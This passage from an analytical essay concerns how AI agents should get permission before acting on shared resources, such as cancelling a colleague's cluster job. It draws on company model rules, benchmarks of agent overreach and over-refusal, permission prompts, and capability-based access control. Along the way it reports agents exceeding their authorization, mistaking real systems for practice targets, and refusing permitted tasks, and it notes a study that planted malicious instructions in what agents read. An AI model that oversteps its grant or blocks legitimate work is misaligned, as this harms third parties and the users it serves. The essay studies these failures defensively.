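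On October 29, 2026, OpenAI moved the side-effects rule from "root" level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to "user" level, which users and developers can explicitly override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also clarified its guidance on authorization and trade-offs between goals. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he relays an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice because users could already accept side effects.

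The new level is right for the user's own files, because a user who wants to delete old drafts without a backup should be able to tell the agent to do so. It is less suitable for side effects on other people, because the user can switch off a rule that protects a colleague. OpenAI's root-level rules against illegal conduct still apply, but they protect the colleague only where the law does.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution leaves more to judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within what people have asked and authorized, handling entrusted access responsibly, and not harming third parties on a principal's behalf. When Claude meets an obstacle such as a denied permission, it should be especially careful before concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and it may report that it can't do the task. If another agent relays an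 approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved.

The companies largely agree on what an agent should do, but OpenAI's rules are easier to check by machine. OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a form with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A program can easily enforce a spending limit written this way, whereas applying "act like a conscientious professional" requires judgment each time. But the form has no field for an owner's consent. Anthropic's rule about third parties comes closer to covering consent, but an agent can override someone's decision without measurably harming them.

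Both companies also warn their models against assuming that a situation is only a test. OpenAI's root-level rules now require a model to treat its side effects as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This requirement directly addresses the mistake of the agents that took real companies' systems for practice targets. But OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

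### Do strict presumptions make agents useless?

An agent that applied every restrictive presumption strictly would do very little. As the AgentBoundary tests showed, a model that avoids nearly every forbidden action can leave most of the permitted but risky-looking tasks undone. A user who has to approve every step may also switch the checks off or decide that doing the job himself is quicker.

A presumption's strictness can vary with who owns the property and whether the agent can undo the action. Auto mode already works partly this way, since it lets the agent edit files in the project folder without a check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and may look for a safer method, so it often only has to try again after a mistaken block.

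Even so, small error rates add up. If a session had 100 ordinary actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, about a third of such sessions would contain at least one wrongful block. These blocks probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so some users would see many and others almost none.

*MobileGrail* also offers evidence that an agent can become safer without refusing more. Zhang and colleagues built 210 phone tasks in which an agent does something unauthorized, and paired each with a task in which the user has authorized the same action. An earlier checking system that looks for signs of risk stopped 39.3% of the violations but also interrupted 57.1% of the permitted tasks. Their small model, trained to track what the user had authorized, stopped 76.2% of the violations and interrupted 15.7% of the permitted tasks.

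A separate experiment compared 35 pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether the user had authorized them. A version of the model that kept a running record of the user's permissions judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, while the model without the record did so in only 7. The sample is small, and interrupting 15.7% of permitted tasks would still annoy people, but the results suggest that much over-refusal comes from judging actions by their appearance.

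An agent should require less evidence of permission when it can undo an action, but being able to undo the action does not give it permission. *MobileGrail* counts deleting a photo without authorization as a violation even if the photo is still in the trash, because the user temporarily loses control of it. Some actions also only look reversible. An agent can restart a cancelled job but can't recover the job's place in the queue, and it can't undo reading a private file.

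### An order for applying them

The following sequence is a synthesis, since no court, company or researcher cited here has put all these presumptions in order. It deals with the owner's permission before the user's, because a clear instruction from the user can't replace the owner's consent.

1. The agent looks for the facts. If a quick and permitted search shows which object the user meant, or who owns it, the agent needs no presumption on that point.
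2. If the owner or the system has refused access, the agent stops using that route and doesn't look for a way around the refusal. The user can't lift a refusal that was someone else's to make.
3. If the object belongs to someone else, or the agent can't tell, the agent needs a sign that the owner allows this kind of act, such as a custom, a group rule or a message. Its ability to reach the object doesn't count.
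4. If the act is on a list of dangerous powers, the user must have named it. General words don't suffice.
5. For everything else, the agent reads general words in light of the main task. It includes the steps that the task can't do without, and fills in details for which it has evidence, but adds no new operations.
6. Any choice that still rests only on the agent's own guess is unauthorized. If the object is the user's and the agent can easily undo the action, it may go ahead and tell him what it assumed. Otherwise it asks or leaves the object alone.

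Suppose the user says "cancel my job" and the queue shows two jobs with similar names, both submitted from the group's shared account. Nobody has refused access, but the agent can't tell whose jobs they are, so it treats them as someone else's. If the group has no rule about cancelling each other's jobs, the agent doesn't cancel either one. If the rules let any member cancel any job, the agent has the owners' permission but still needs the user's. He asked it to cancel a job, but a similar name is weak evidence of which one he meant. Cancelling the wrong job could destroy its results, so the agent has to ask him.

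The third step would interrupt much ordinary work on shared drives, where files often have no recorded owner and nobody has written down who may change what. A group can avoid most of these interruptions by agreeing once on a rule, for example that any member's agent may move files in the shared folder but only the person who created a file may delete it.

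## When should an agent stop and ask, and whom?

An agent should ask when the harm it risks by guessing wrong outweighs the trouble of asking. It also has to ask someone who can settle the doubt. If a user tells an agent to cancel a job and the agent might cancel a colleague's job by mistake, the user can say which job he meant, but only the colleague can agree to lose hers. Asking works less well in practice, because agents ask less often when they act than when they judge an action in the abstract, and people often approve requests without reading them.

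### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has looked up everything it easily can and still isn't sure whether it's allowed to cancel a job. It can cancel the job, ask first, or leave the job alone. Let p be the chance that it has permission, B the benefit of cancelling if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the downside of asking, including the delay and interruption. Leaving the job alone has a value of 0.

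Suppose an agent that acts without asking gains B with probability p and otherwise loses L. If it asks first, it loses c whatever the answer is, and then acts only if the answer is yes. Asking is therefore better than acting without asking when (1 − p)L is greater than c, and better than not acting at all when pB is greater than c.

Suppose p = 0.9, B = 10 and c = 1. If a mistake could only affect another of the user's own jobs, he might lose 5. If it could affect a colleague's job, her loss might add 95.

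| | Formula | Only the user can lose (L = 5) | The colleague can lose too (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | pB − (1 − p)L | 8.5 | −1 |
| Ask | pB − c | 8 | 8 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case the agent should go ahead, because the expected loss of 0.5 is smaller than the loss from stopping to ask. In the second it should ask, even though it is just as likely to have permission. With these numbers, asking is better than acting whenever the total loss would be above 10, so the agent doesn't need a precise estimate of the colleague's loss.

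*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz, describes an early program that made this choice, a Microsoft email assistant called LookOut. It estimated from each message how likely the user was to want an appointment, then opened the calendar, asked, or did nothing. Horvitz showed that acting is better than doing nothing once that probability passes a threshold, which in the notation above is L / (B + L). The threshold is one-third when L is 5 and about 91% when L is 100. Horvitz counted only each outcome's value to the user, which suits the user's own calendar but would leave out the effects on the colleague.

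In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to agents built on language models. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. These tasks mainly involve missing information, so they don't show how well the method works when an agent lacks permission.

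A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test on this idea, using tasks in which one person knows facts that are in neither the request nor the records. A program calculates how much each hidden fact could change the best plan, so human judges don't have to decide whether a question was useful.

### The user can answer only half the question

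Here, p is the chance that the agent has permission from both the user and the colleague. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user means this job and 60% sure that the colleague would allow the agent to cancel it. If the two are independent, p is 0.57, and cancelling is worth −37.3.

When the agent asks, the user confirms that he meant this job, but his answer raises p only to 0.6. Cancelling is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so the agent should still leave the job alone. It would have done the same after a no, so asking had a net value of −1. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states a related principle, that an answer has no positive value as information if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its options. Here the answer changes a belief, but too little to affect the decision.

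The colleague's answer would help more. If she agrees, the remaining doubt is whether the user meant this job, and a mistake about that would harm only him. Cancelling is then worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25, or 8.5 if the agent checks with him first. On these numbers, the agent gains most by asking the person whose answer is most in doubt.

If the user says his colleague Dana gave him permission, the agent has good reason to raise its 60% estimate. But with 100 at stake, a 1% chance that he is wrong is an expected loss of 1, the same as the loss from asking Dana, so the agent would have to be more than 99% sure before skipping the question.

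### A truthful answer and a common scale

The rule assumes that whoever answers tells the truth and makes no mistakes. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies AI agents that remember their users' preferences, shows how to relax this assumption. Its model gives every error the same penalty, so the total penalty for asking is the penalty for the question itself plus the probability of a wrong answer.

On the cluster, a mistaken yes is much worse than a mistaken no. Let h be the share of unpermitted acts that the person would refuse, and assume that they approve every permitted one. Asking is then worth:

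pB − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − c

With p = 0.9 and L = 100, asking is better than leaving the job alone only if h is above 20%. If the person approves everything, h is 0 and asking is worth −2, which is worse than acting without asking because the question takes the person's time without preventing any harm.

The rule also adds the user's 5 to the colleague's 95, though the two haven't agreed on a common scale. The agent may have little idea what a week of the colleague's computing is worth. A rough estimate is often enough to show that the agent should ask, but it wouldn't justify acting against her interests.

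### A right is not a price

A more serious objection also applies to agents that only weigh losses: the colleague's right to decide isn't one more cost.

The rule is partly consistent with this, because it counts B only if the agent has permission. Once the colleague has refused, p is 0 and cancelling has a value of −L, however much the user would gain.

The problem returns when the agent is unsure whether she would agree. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that she would, and a mistake would mean a loss of only 2. The expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the trouble of asking, so under the rule the agent should go ahead. This gives her right to decide less weight than a moment's trouble. Or suppose the benefit is 1,000, the loss is 100, nobody can reach her, and the chance that she would agree is only 10%. The expected value of acting is 100 − 90 = 10, so under the rule the agent should act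 even though she would probably not agree.

The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether a question is worth asking than for deciding whether the agent needs consent. For someone else's property, the agent should treat a sign of the owner's consent as a separate requirement. *Proactive Service Agents* makes a similar separation for the user by keeping a ledger of permissions apart from the agent's beliefs. The ledger changes only when an answer contains a verified permission, however strongly the agent believes that someone would agree.

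### Do agents ask when they should?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario contains an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

Other tests often merge questions that ask for a fact with questions that ask for permission. An agent needs a fact if the user says "move the final report" and two files have that name. It needs permission if the user says "clean up generated files" and the agent is about to delete one permanently. In the 12 scenarios that plainly left out a needed fact, all ten models asked for it in every trial. They did far better than the programming agents that guessed at vague targets in the tests by Ji and colleagues, but these ten models were only judging a proposed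 action.

The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, each designed to differ in only one feature: whether the user asked for the action, how much is at stake, whether the agent can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. No set of pairs varies who owns the object. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also differed in another way, so their results are less reliable.

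The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. When the request no longer covered the action, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The three computer-science students who labelled the scenarios were more tolerant. Most of them thought the agent could go ahead with 8 of the 12 unrequested actions. In one of these scenarios, the user asks for a review of tomorrow's calendar and a report of any conflicts, and the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 p.m. Three students can't represent users in general, let alone the other people who might be at that meeting.

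Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked permission less often than they had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask in 47.5% of its judgments, but only 4.2% of its tasks ended in a question. The rate fell from 32.5% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 19.2% to 15.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experiment doesn't show why, because more than one thing changed at once. A model could still ask, but it had to come up with its own action instead of responding to a proposed one, and nothing mentioned permission. A menu that lists "ask for permission" may remind a model to consider asking, which a real task wouldn't do. Whatever the cause, a model's answers about hypothetical actions probably overstate how often it will check with anyone.

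Written rules helped a great deal in a separate check of three models, which chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time when a policy stated what required approval. A research group could therefore make its agents more cautious by telling them to ask before changing anything another member submitted, provided the agents can see who submitted it.

Agents also need to ask questions that the reply can settle. Whenever an agent ended with a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." Agents acted after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 65.0% of questions that offered alternatives and 33.3% of questions about timing. They were mostly right not to act in the other cases, since "yes" doesn't answer a question like "should I cancel job 41 or job 42?"

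### Does asking prevent overreach?

In AuthorizationBench, agents could contact a simulated user at any time. They overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the other runs. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, its software, its reasoning effort and the task's subject, the odds of overreach were still about 40% lower when agents consulted the user.

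This doesn't establish that asking kept the agents within their permissions. Some tasks may have made the boundary easier to notice, which could lead an agent both to ask and to hold back. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overreach, the agent asked its first question only after the first overreach, too late to prevent it. These late questions could make asking look less useful than it is, because nearly all of those 214 runs still count as runs with a consultation.

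The gap in overreach rates between runs with and without a consultation varied widely by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash seldom asked, but when it did, it overreached in only 3 of 143 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort asked much more often, but it overreached at nearly the same rate with a consultation (15.3%) as without one (16.8%).

The simulated user was also idealized, since it always answered and was instructed to refuse every unauthorized act. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone treats the association as a causal benefit. A stronger test would randomly require some agents to ask and compare them with agents left to decide for themselves whether to ask.

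### People who approve without reading

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's account of auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently look at some requests more closely than others.

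Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% among people who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

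This was the developer's own study, published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, whereas a command to delete a colleague's job looks just like one to delete the user's own, and the classifier can't see the owner's name in the queue. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would protect the colleague.

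Even so, if users refuse only 13.6% of unpermitted acts, asking in the 100-point case becomes slightly worse than leaving the job alone, with a value of −0.64.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people more attentive. Its 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and messages, of which 7 went beyond the user's request. Those who reviewed every action let through 40.3% of the overreach. An automatic reviewer did no better, letting through about 46%. At the participants' rate, asking in the example is worth about 4.

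Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw descriptions of everyday actions rather than programming commands, they answered only 18 prompts, and they should have refused more than a third of those prompts. People probably pay more attention when an agent rarely asks and usually has a good reason to.

Setting rules beforehand didn't solve the problem. Yan let another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when asked. The share of overreach they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than the share stopped by the people who reviewed every action.

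An agent also shouldn't treat a run of approvals as evidence that the user wants the next action, because those approvals may reflect habit or a deadline. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

Some prompts give the user too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file problems involving agents and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script without showing its contents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action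 itself.

The question "Delete job 4127?" gives the user no reason to stop. A better question would be "Job 4127 has been running under Dana's name for six days. Is that the one you meant?" It takes longer to read, but it alerts the user that the job may belong to someone else.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial products, the alternative to frequent prompts is often an automatic reviewer over which users have little or no control. Users can also interrupt an agent without being prompted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users do this more often, though they also approve more actions automatically. Interrupting helps only if the user notices the problem in time, and the colleague can't interrupt because they aren't watching the session.

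### Finding and asking the owner

Researchers have mostly studied whether agents ask their users. To work out how an agent should approach an outside owner, we still largely have to reason from what has gone wrong.

The agent first has to find out who can decide. A job queue may name the person who submitted each job, a shared file may record who created it, and a website may publish a contact address. If everyone submits jobs through one account, an administrator may still be able to tell who submitted which. The agent has to stay within its permissions while it searches, so it may be allowed to read the queue but not a colleague's email. A name isn't always enough, because the person named may lack authority over the property. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired security testers to break into a county courthouse, and the county sheriff arrested them because he believed the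 state had no authority to permit it.

The owner may already have answered in a group rule, a licence or a note beside the file, and reading it costs her nothing.

If the agent does need to contact her, it should normally check with the user first, even though the arithmetic favored starting with the colleague. A message from the user's account speaks in his name and may reveal what he is working on, much as the agent that posted its user's code on a forum did. The agent can check both which job he meant and whether to message her by asking, "That job is Dana's. Did you mean it, and shall I ask her?" If he meant his own job, the agent doesn't need to contact Dana.

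In its message to Dana, the agent should say that it is an AI agent, who it is working for, which job it wants to cancel, and what she would lose. Leaving out a fact that would make her refuse would undermine her consent.

It is often best for the agent to ask Dana to cancel the job herself. Then the agent never touches her property and doesn't have to verify that a reply came from her. If she would rather have the agent cancel it, she should reply from an account she controls.

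Asking also takes up the owner's time, and the user can't agree to that on the owner's behalf. One polite question is harmless, but the maintainer of a popular project might receive hundreds a week from different agents. An agent with little to gain should leave the property alone rather than ask, and an agent that has been refused shouldn't rephrase the question and ask again.

### When nobody answers

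When a user ignored its question, LookOut sensibly waited for a while, longer if the user seemed likely to want help, and then withdrew the question without acting. Claude Code's auto mode has a comparable limit on blocked actions. After three in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

An owner's silence doesn't make her consent any more likely, so in the example the probability that she consents, p, is still 0.6 and cancelling the job is still worth −34. The agent can't tell whether she has seen the message. Even OpenAI's notice to Services Australia went unread at first.

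Adding a deadline doesn't help much. If the agent writes "I will cancel this at five unless you object", it is making up a rule that the colleague never accepted. The group could adopt a rule like this itself, such as letting anyone cancel a job if its owner hasn't answered a warning within two days. Her silence would then count as consent, because she had joined a group with that rule and knew what would happen if she didn't reply.

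While the agent waits to hear from the running job's owner, it can do whatever doesn't depend on her answer, such as putting the user's new job in the queue, looking for free machines elsewhere, and telling him what it has left undone and why. It can also ask an administrator, if the cluster's rules give administrators power over members' jobs. Unless there is a real emergency, it should leave her job running.

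The colleague may reply the next morning that she no longer needs the job. By then the user may have found other machines or changed his mind, so the agent should check that his request still stands before it cancels anything.

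## Can technical permissions keep an agent off other people's assets?

Technical permissions can keep an agent away from someone else's property if a system records who owns it and checks that record before every action. These limits hold even when the agent fails to ask or the user approves a request without reading it. But most current permissions limit the kind of action rather than whose property it affects, and they can't protect property if no system records who owns it.

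### The confused deputy

In the 1970s a company called Tymshare sold time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how one of the company's programs destroyed a billing file while working exactly as its programmers had intended.

The program was a compiler, which translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Users could name a file where it would save debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and saved them in a file called STAT in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

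The billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A user learned its name and told the compiler to save the debugging notes there. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The notes replaced the billing information.

The user had no right to overwrite BILL, and Tymshare had given the compiler its licence so that it could save statistics. The compiler had authority from both, and it used Tymshare's for the user's purpose. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

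Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem. A rule against writing to BILL would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and a rule against writing to the whole directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare's programmers added a command that let the compiler select which of its two authorities to use. That would have protected BILL, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system also controlled access to things other than files.

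An AI agent on a shared cluster is in a similar position. The user says "cancel my job", but the agent acts through an account that can delete every job in the group. The agent is also easier to confuse than the compiler, which wrote to exactly the file the user had named, because it chooses the job itself and may be influenced by anything it reads along the way.

### Least privilege and security capabilities

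Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The compiler needed to write to STAT, but Tymshare let it write to the whole directory.

Hardy's solution uses what computer scientists call a capability, a token that identifies one object and carries the right to use it in a certain way. "Security capability" is a clearer name, since the term doesn't refer to ability. The compiler would hold a security capability for STAT, and each user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without the right to write to BILL would have no such security capability to pass, so the compiler wouldn't need to check any names. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show how to get the same effect on an ordinary operating system. A separate launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open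 file instead of its name.

A cluster could likewise issue a token for each job to the person who submits it, and the user could give the agent the tokens for his own jobs. An agent that carelessly picked the closest name might still cancel the wrong job, but it would be one of the user's. The colleague would lose nothing, and the agent wouldn't have to work out who owned each job. The protection would disappear if the group's members all kept their tokens in a folder that any member's agent could read.

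Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because the agent chooses its own plan and different plans need different permissions. If a system grants whatever the chosen plan requires, the agent has a lot of influence over its own permissions. Prudentia, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, instead gives the agent the rules while it is planning, so it can choose a plan that needs less access.

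### The intersection rule

Many agents run with their user's login. WorkOS's *Delegated access for AI agents* (2026) illustrates the danger with an engineer who has full access to a company's infrastructure and asks an agent to "clean up old resources". The agent deletes a copy of a live database, which the engineer's permissions allow.

WorkOS, which sells login systems, recommends the intersection rule, under which an agent may do only what its own role and its user's current rights both allow. Suppose a support agent's role covers reading tickets, updating tickets and reading customer data. Its user may read tickets, delete records, export data and use the administrator's tools. The agent may then only read tickets. To apply the rule, the system must give the agent its own identity and check the user's rights at each action, since the user could lose them while the agent is working.

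*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a more precise version. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the prohibited combinations of actions X. When one party delegates to another, their scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The agent keeps only the permissions found in both the user's scope and its own role, but it inherits every prohibition found in either. For example, if the user's scope forbids sending email after reading confidential records, the agent can't do this, even if its own role has no such rule.

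Suppose the user can view, submit and cancel any of his group's jobs on the cluster, and the agent's role allows it to view and cancel jobs anywhere. The intersection lets the agent view and cancel any of the group's jobs, including the colleague's. The same happens on a shared drive where every member can edit every file. The rule limits the agent to what the user is technically able to do, but that often includes changing things he has no permission to change. An administrator could narrow the agent's role to jobs that the user submitted, but the cluster would then have to record who submitted each one.

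### Credentials that show who sent the agent

An outside service often can't tell whether a request comes from a person or an agent, or what the person asked the agent to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes that the agent carry three linked tokens. One identifies the user, as an ordinary online login does. Another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The third, a delegation token, states that the user has authorized the agent and specifies the purpose, limits and expiry of that authorization. The user signs this token cryptographically, so the agent can't forge or alter it.

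A service that received these tokens could check them, keep a record and refuse anything outside the stated limits. The tokens are better evidence than a user-agent string, which any software can falsify. The service could also verify the agent's authority in some cases where agency law relies on appearances.

The delegation token proves only that the user sent the agent, not that the store admits agents or that a colleague agreed to lose her job. The service also has to enforce the limits. If it doesn't, it could accept a valid token and let the agent do anything the user could. Users may also have to sign in separately for each service, and the company that issues the identity tokens could track which services a person's agents use.

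The Model Context Protocol links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent links agents to each other. Zhu and Cai conclude that these standards help systems work together but don't establish that a delegation is trustworthy.

### From a sentence to a scope

A service can enforce a limit only if someone has turned the user's words into a form that software can check. Today that form is usually a scope in OAuth, the standard that lets one application access a person's account on another without the password. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a "files.read" scope, which lets an agent read files but doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them, or that the permission ends with the task.

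South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules for the user to review. For example, a user might allow an agent into a project's folders but not the financial ones, and the model would list the folders in each group. South and colleagues consider plain language too imprecise to be the only safeguard. They prefer to limit resources rather than tasks, because a system can list resources but often can't list tasks. They leave testing how reliably a model translates the rules to later work.

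#### Choosing the tools

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tested a related design, in which the server that issues permissions receives the user's original request through a trusted intermediary. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model judges whether the agent needs it for the task.

The model judged 96% of tool requests correctly when a task needed one tool, 86% when it needed two and 72% when it needed three. Accuracy fell mostly because the model refused tools the agent needed. In the three-tool tasks, it approved 57% of valid requests. A single missing tool can make a task fail, so these errors add up, and the under-scoping rate reached 78%. The model did better on a public set of tasks that spelled out their steps more clearly, approving 86% of valid requests when three tools were needed.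 Vague instructions therefore cause problems here too, though the agent is more likely to be unable to finish its task than to overreach.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses a faster method. A small model compares the meaning of the request with that of every available permission, and the system grants the closest matches, up to a fixed number. In about 90% of test requests, it found all the permissions needed, even when choosing among more than 3,100 operations. Compared with passing on all the user's permissions, it removed 99.5% of the unnecessary ones.

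For the request "cancel my job", both systems should give the agent permission to use the cancel command. The agent could then still cancel the colleague's job, because the systems limit which kinds of operation it can perform, not which particular things those operations can affect.

#### Choosing the details

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to authorize the details of an action as well. If a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, an ordinary OAuth scope can only permit transfers in general. Narrower scopes don't help much, because the right amount may depend on something nobody knows yet.

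One system sends the user's request to each service involved. Before the agent acts, each service uses a language model to work out which command to expect. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of his Citi balance from his Chase account. Chase expects a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101.

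In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered commands, such as payments with the wrong amount or recipient. The researchers wrote these tests themselves, and they expect translation errors on more complex tasks. They think most of those errors would lead to an extra question for the user, since the system refuses anything it doesn't expect. Every service would also need its own language model and would receive the user's whole request.

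This method suits the cluster well when the user has only one job. The cluster could translate "cancel my job" as "cancel the job that this user submitted" and find the job's number in its own records. If the user had two jobs, the request wouldn't specify which one to cancel. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user has already resolved it.

### Delegation that can only shrink

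An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which may hand part of that to a third. CAPMAS prevents any of them from widening the permissions they receive. It uses a kind of token called a Macaroon, which contains a list of restrictions and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a message and that nobody can practically run backwards. For a cancelled job, the chain might look like this:

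- sig₀ = HMAC(secret, "request 123")
- sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "group's jobs only")
- sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "cancel only")

Only the server that issued the token knows the secret. Each agent passes on the list of restrictions with the latest signature. An agent that receives sig₂ can add a restriction by computing sig₃, without contacting the server. It would need sig₁ to remove "cancel only", but it never received sig₁ and can't work it out from sig₂. When someone uses the token, the server recalculates the signature from the secret and the list, and rejects the token if the signatures don't match.

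This guarantees that permissions never grow along the chain, but they may be too broad from the start. If the first token covers all the group's jobs and no agent narrows it, the last agent can still cancel the colleague's jobs. An agent that passes on a narrower token also keeps its own broader one. Veski and colleagues assume that the software running the agents is honest, although the language models inside it may make mistakes.

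Developers can also train a model to give its helper agents less access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a case in which a main agent had to check whether a boundary change was justified, and assigned satellite images, survey measurements and a legal definition to three helpers. The trained model gave each helper fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

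### "Cancel my job" as an enforceable grant

Suppose the agent searches the queue and picks job 4127, which is actually Dana's. The user's three-word instruction could become a grant with the following fields, and the cluster would check each one before running the command.

| Field | Value | What the cluster refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Cancel | Deleting saved results or changing the job's settings |
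| Job number | 4127 | Cancelling any other job |
| Submitted by | The user | Cancelling 4127 if somebody else submitted it |
| Expiry | One use, before 5 p.m. today | Using the grant again, or using it tomorrow |

The job number doesn't protect Dana's job from the agent, although it looks like the most precise limit. The agent supplied the number because the user never mentioned one, so the cluster would enforce the agent's mistake. The "submitted by" field protects her job because the cluster checks it against a record that the agent didn't write.

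If Dana has agreed to the cancellation, she could issue a second grant for the same job, with an expiry time she chooses. The cluster would then carry out the command only if the user had asked for it and the job was either his or covered by a grant from its owner. This would enforce the user's permission and the owner's consent separately, and the agent couldn't supply either itself.

The technology for such a rule already exists. Some systems grant access based on relationships between people and objects, for example by letting a document's owner open it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) add agents to such systems. Their framework checks every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority someone delegated to it, and it can attach conditions such as a time limit. They prove that the additions preserve the existing rules and measure how much the extra checks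 slow the system down, but they don't test whether agents using the framework overreach less.

#### What the fields can't say

If everyone in the group submits jobs through one account, the "submitted by" field has the same value for every job. The grant would then let the agent cancel Dana's job, and adding more fields wouldn't help, because the system has no record of whose job it is.

The grant also can't control how the agent uses what it reads. An agent needs to read the queue to find the user's job, and the cluster can permit that, but it can't detect whether the agent also uses the list to work out what Dana is researching. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues more generally that a written requirement doesn't guarantee protection if no system can observe or enforce it. A "purpose" field might still be useful in a later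 investigation, but the agent would fill it in itself.

Even a correct cancellation can hurt someone else. Dana may have set up a job that starts when the user's job finishes and uses its results. If the agent cancels the user's job, it satisfies every field in the grant, but Dana's job never starts. The cluster could warn the agent about jobs that depend on the user's job, but only if Dana has registered the dependency.

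Consent can also change after an agent makes a request but before the request takes effect. Shajari's system gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. If an agent queues an order under version 41 and its authority then shrinks, the number rises to 42, and a checkpoint rejects the old order just before it would take effect. On the cluster, a similar check could block a cancellation that was still waiting when Dana withdrew her agreement. Shajari tested the system only on simulated trading, though it is designed to accept a resource owner's policies as an input.

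### Does a narrow grant prevent harm?

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of narrow permissions after an agent has made a bad choice. He gave five small language models tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. He then froze each model's next request and sent it unchanged to a service under different permissions, so any difference in the outcome came from the permissions.

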